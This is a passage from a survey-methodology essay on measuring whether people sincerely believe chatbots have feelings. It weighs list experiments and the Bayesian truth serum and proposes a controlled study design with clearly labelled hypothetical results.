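*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes making list experiments more precise by also asking the question directly. The method assumes that people who openly say yes are telling the truth, and uses the list only to estimate how many of the others are hiding something. That assumption is reasonable for drug use, which few people would falsely admit, but risky for belief in AI feelings, because a polite or playful participant may say yes without meaning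 it.

According to Blair and colleagues, people hide an answer only if they think of someone who might learn it, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to be worse off for giving the other one. An anonymous respondent to an online survey may have no idea what the researcher thinks about chatbots, and so may have little reason to hide an answer. List experiments also can't reveal a belief that people are too embarrassed to admit to themselves. The nearest application to AI minds is Chupilkin's *Hidden Topics* (2026), which used list experiments to look for beliefs that language models might hide. No one appears to have run a list experiment yet on what people believe about AI feelings.

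### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that rewards honest answers even when nobody knows the truth. Participants answer a question and predict how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

The method relies on people's common tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Suppose believers in AI feelings guess that 30 percent of participants will say yes, while everyone else guesses 10 percent. The average guess must be below 30 percent, so a believer will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common and therefore to pay well. Likewise, a non-believer will expect "no" to pay well. If everybody else is honest, each person can expect to earn most by being honest too.

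The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who gave it and the geometric mean of the shares participants predicted. Suppose 20 percent say "yes" and 80 percent say "no", while the average predictions were 10 and 90 percent. Each "yes" then scores log(20/10), or 0.69, and each "no" scores log(80/90), or −0.12. Participants also lose points for inaccurate predictions. A believer who predicted 30 percent "yes" would lose about 0.03.

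The method has done poorly in recent tests. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, randomly assigned 877 people to ordinary payment or to one of two versions of the truth serum. In both versions, people heard that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top half would earn up to £1 extra. In one version, they could receive part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the promise was real. Neville and Williams expected people in the truth serum groups to agree more with unflattering statements about themselves, but they agreed less than people who received ordinary payment. Perhaps the talk of an algorithm that could detect lies made them more concerned about how they looked. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, had earlier failed to replicate a positive result. Both teams committed to a plan before collecting data,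 which makes the failures more convincing.

In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Schoenegger (2021) proposed the method for surveys on philosophical questions, because researchers can't mark the answers right or wrong. The same is true of questions about AI feelings, but nobody seems to have tried the method on them, and it may work badly. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about the AI of 2034, people typically overestimated how seriously others took the possibility that it would have subjective experience. If people make the same mistake about today's chatbots, "yes" will be less common than predicted and sceptical answers will earn the bonus. Participants paid halfway through the study might then learn that answering "no" earns them more.

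### Which design deals with which confound

The table includes three controls from earlier experiments: hints in both directions to limit demand effects, a change in who asks the question, and a comparison object of equal value.

| Confound | Design that removes or exposes it | Result that suggests belief | Result that suggests the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness to the chatbot | Separate questioner | Same answer to a chatbot and to a form | Higher answer when the chatbot asks |
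| Embarrassment, or a wish to fit in | List experiment; in theory, truth serum | List estimate close to the direct answer | A clear gap in either direction |
| Demand | Hints in both directions; later retest in an unrelated survey | Answers hardly move | Answers follow the hint |
| Loyalty to a group | Inference test; private choice | Accepts unwelcome consequences | Repeats the claim and ignores its consequences |
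| Pretence or figurative speech | Literalness probe; fictional character | "Literally", and outside the story too | "In a manner of speaking" |
| "Feels" in the sense of "detects" | Literalness probe; thermostat | Yes for the chatbot, no for the thermostat | Yes for both |
| No opinion | "Don't know" option; retest | Same answer weeks later | "Don't know", or a different answer |
| Empathy or dislike of cruelty | Private payment, also offered for a fictional character | Pays more for the chatbot | Pays the same for both |
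| Concern for property | Object of equal value | Spares the chatbot more often | Spares both equally often |
| Caution under uncertainty | Probability question | Pays and thinks feelings likely | Pays and thinks feelings unlikely |

No single row is enough to isolate belief. A participant who says they mean it literally may be trying to please the researcher, and one whose answer stays the same for weeks may be using "feels" to mean "detects" throughout.

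### A study of one chatbot

A full study could combine these designs to test belief about a widely used chatbot. Researchers would recruit 4,000 adults from a nationally representative panel, because people on Prolific answer questions about AI differently from the general population. In the first week, participants would answer many questions about animals, machines and stories, including whether they have an opinion on the chatbot's feelings and, if so, how likely they think it is to have any.

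A week later, everyone talks with the chatbot for ten minutes. They also use a thermostat that displays messages such as "I feel cold", and read a passage from a novel in which the heroine describes her loneliness. The thermostat and the heroine resemble the chatbot more closely than the plate and rock that Ladak and colleagues had people rate. The thermostat detects temperature and displays the word "feel", so people who use the word loosely or aren't reading should answer yes for it. The heroine describes her feelings as eloquently as any chatbot, but everybody knows she is fictional.

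The participants are then asked whether the chatbot has feelings, and they answer yes, no or "don't know". The chatbot itself asks half of them. The other half answer on a form on a separate website, which states that the chatbot will not see their answer. Within each half, 1,000 people read that the researchers expect most people to say yes, and 1,000 read that they expect most to say no. Everyone uses the form to answer the questions about the thermostat and the heroine.

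The other measures follow in a fixed order, starting with the inference questions, which are mixed with unrelated ones. The private payments come after the main question because the prospect of harm can make a machine seem more like a victim. The literalness probe is the last measure because it might alter the other answers. Participants then say what they thought the study was about. Five weeks later, a survey with a different title repeats the questions from the first week. Half of the participants then read the explanation of how chatbots produce emotional language, the other half read the experts' verdict, and all answer once more.

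A separate sample of 4,000 people takes a double list experiment, which would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Another group says directly whether they agree with the same statement.

A few participants may ask a chatbot to answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only 1 percent of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies, but in more than half of those cases, participants had used it for subjective answers, such as attitudes. In a study of whether people believe AI has feelings, researchers would then be recording a chatbot's statement about chatbots as a human opinion.

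Before collecting any data, the researchers publish what each explanation predicts, so that they can't choose an interpretation to suit the results.

| Measure | Belief | Politeness | Pretence | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks, compared with the form | No difference | More yeses to the chatbot | Somewhat more yeses to the chatbot, while the game lasts | No difference |
| Hints in opposite directions | Small difference | Small difference | Small difference | Large difference |
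| "Did you mean that literally?" | Yes | Often no, on the form | No | Whatever seems wanted |
| Deletion harms the chatbot | Usually yes | No particular tendency | Only within the story | Yes, if the link to the study is obvious |
| Private payments | More for the chatbot than for the heroine | Little for either | Similar for both | Little for either |
| Five weeks later | Same answer | Fewer yeses | Fewer yeses | Fewer yeses |

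### Two ways the results could come out

In both of these invented sets of results, 30 percent of participants say the chatbot has feelings, so a newspaper could run the same headline about either.

| | Results A | Results B |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | | |
| Say yes to the chatbot / on the form | 31% / 29% | 38% / 22% |
| Say yes after a high / low hint | 32% / 28% | 36% / 24% |
| Say the thermostat has feelings | 2% | 9% |
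| **Those who said yes about the chatbot** | | |
| Meant it literally | 80% | 25% |
| Say deletion would harm it | 70% | 20% |
| Pay for the chatbot / for the heroine | 40% / 12% | 15% / 14% |
| Say yes again after five weeks | 78% | 35% |
| Meant it literally, see harm in deletion and say yes again | 60% | 7% |

In Results A, the answers hardly change with who asks or what the researchers say they expect. Of those who said yes, 60 percent also meant it literally, reasoned from it and repeated it later. They make up 18 percent of all participants, which is a reasonable minimum for the share who believe. The payments support this reading, since people gave up money for the chatbot far more often than for an imaginary woman. The minimum doesn't require payment because a believer may not care enough to pay. The researchers would still check how likely the payers thought it was that the chatbot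 had feelings. If most of them answered 5 or 10 percent, they probably paid out of caution.

In Results B, 16 points depend on whether the chatbot asks the question, and 12 on the hint. These effects overlap, so subtracting both from 30 would count some of the difference twice. Only a quarter of those who said yes meant it literally, and they paid about as often for the heroine as for the chatbot. The thermostat's 9 percent suggests that some participants were careless or used "feelings" very loosely. Seven percent of those who said yes, or 2 percent of all participants, met all three conditions. That is still some evidence of belief, but the headline figure of 30 percent is 15 times as large.

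Real results would probably be less clear. If 80 percent meant their "yes" literally and 70 percent thought deletion was harmful, but only 35 percent said yes again after five weeks, the conversation may have produced a belief that soon faded. If people said yes just as often on the form but paid nothing on the chatbot's behalf, they might believe it has feelings without caring about them, or they might be repeating a phrase they had read somewhere. Only the inference questions would help distinguish between these two explanations.

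### Whether the questions create the belief

Asking people about a subject can change how they think or act. In the early 1990s, marketing researchers found that households became more likely to buy a car after a survey asked whether they intended to. Similarly, somebody who has never thought about a chatbot's feelings might well start to do so after a conversation, an inference test and an offer to spare it 1,000 insults. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports weak evidence that even asking participants to predict other people's answers changed their own answers.

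The questions themselves could change what participants believe, which is a serious objection to the study. Researchers can partly answer it by measuring the effect. Another 1,000 people could have the conversation but skip every question until the survey five weeks later. If 20 percent of them then say the chatbot has feelings, compared with 26 percent of those who went through the whole procedure, the questions probably added 6 points. If the questions instead led people to drop the belief, the group that skipped them would have the higher percentage. The answers from the first week also help, because researchers can see which participants already held the belief before anybody probed it.

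Researchers could reduce the problem further by giving each person only one of the tests. But then they could not tell whether the people who meant their answer literally were the same people who saw harm in deletion, so they could not calculate the 18 and 2 percent. A sensible compromise is to give half the participants one test each and the other half all of them. If both halves give similar answers on every test, then taking all the tests has had little effect on people's answers.

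Some participants, though, may have no existing belief for the study to disturb. Blair and colleagues assume that each respondent has a true answer, which a survey may or may not record correctly, and they note that this assumption fails for people who hold no particular attitude. Someone who first forms an opinion about a chatbot's feelings during the study may sincerely believe it from then on. Researchers can report the opinion he formed when asked, but should not count him among those who already held it.
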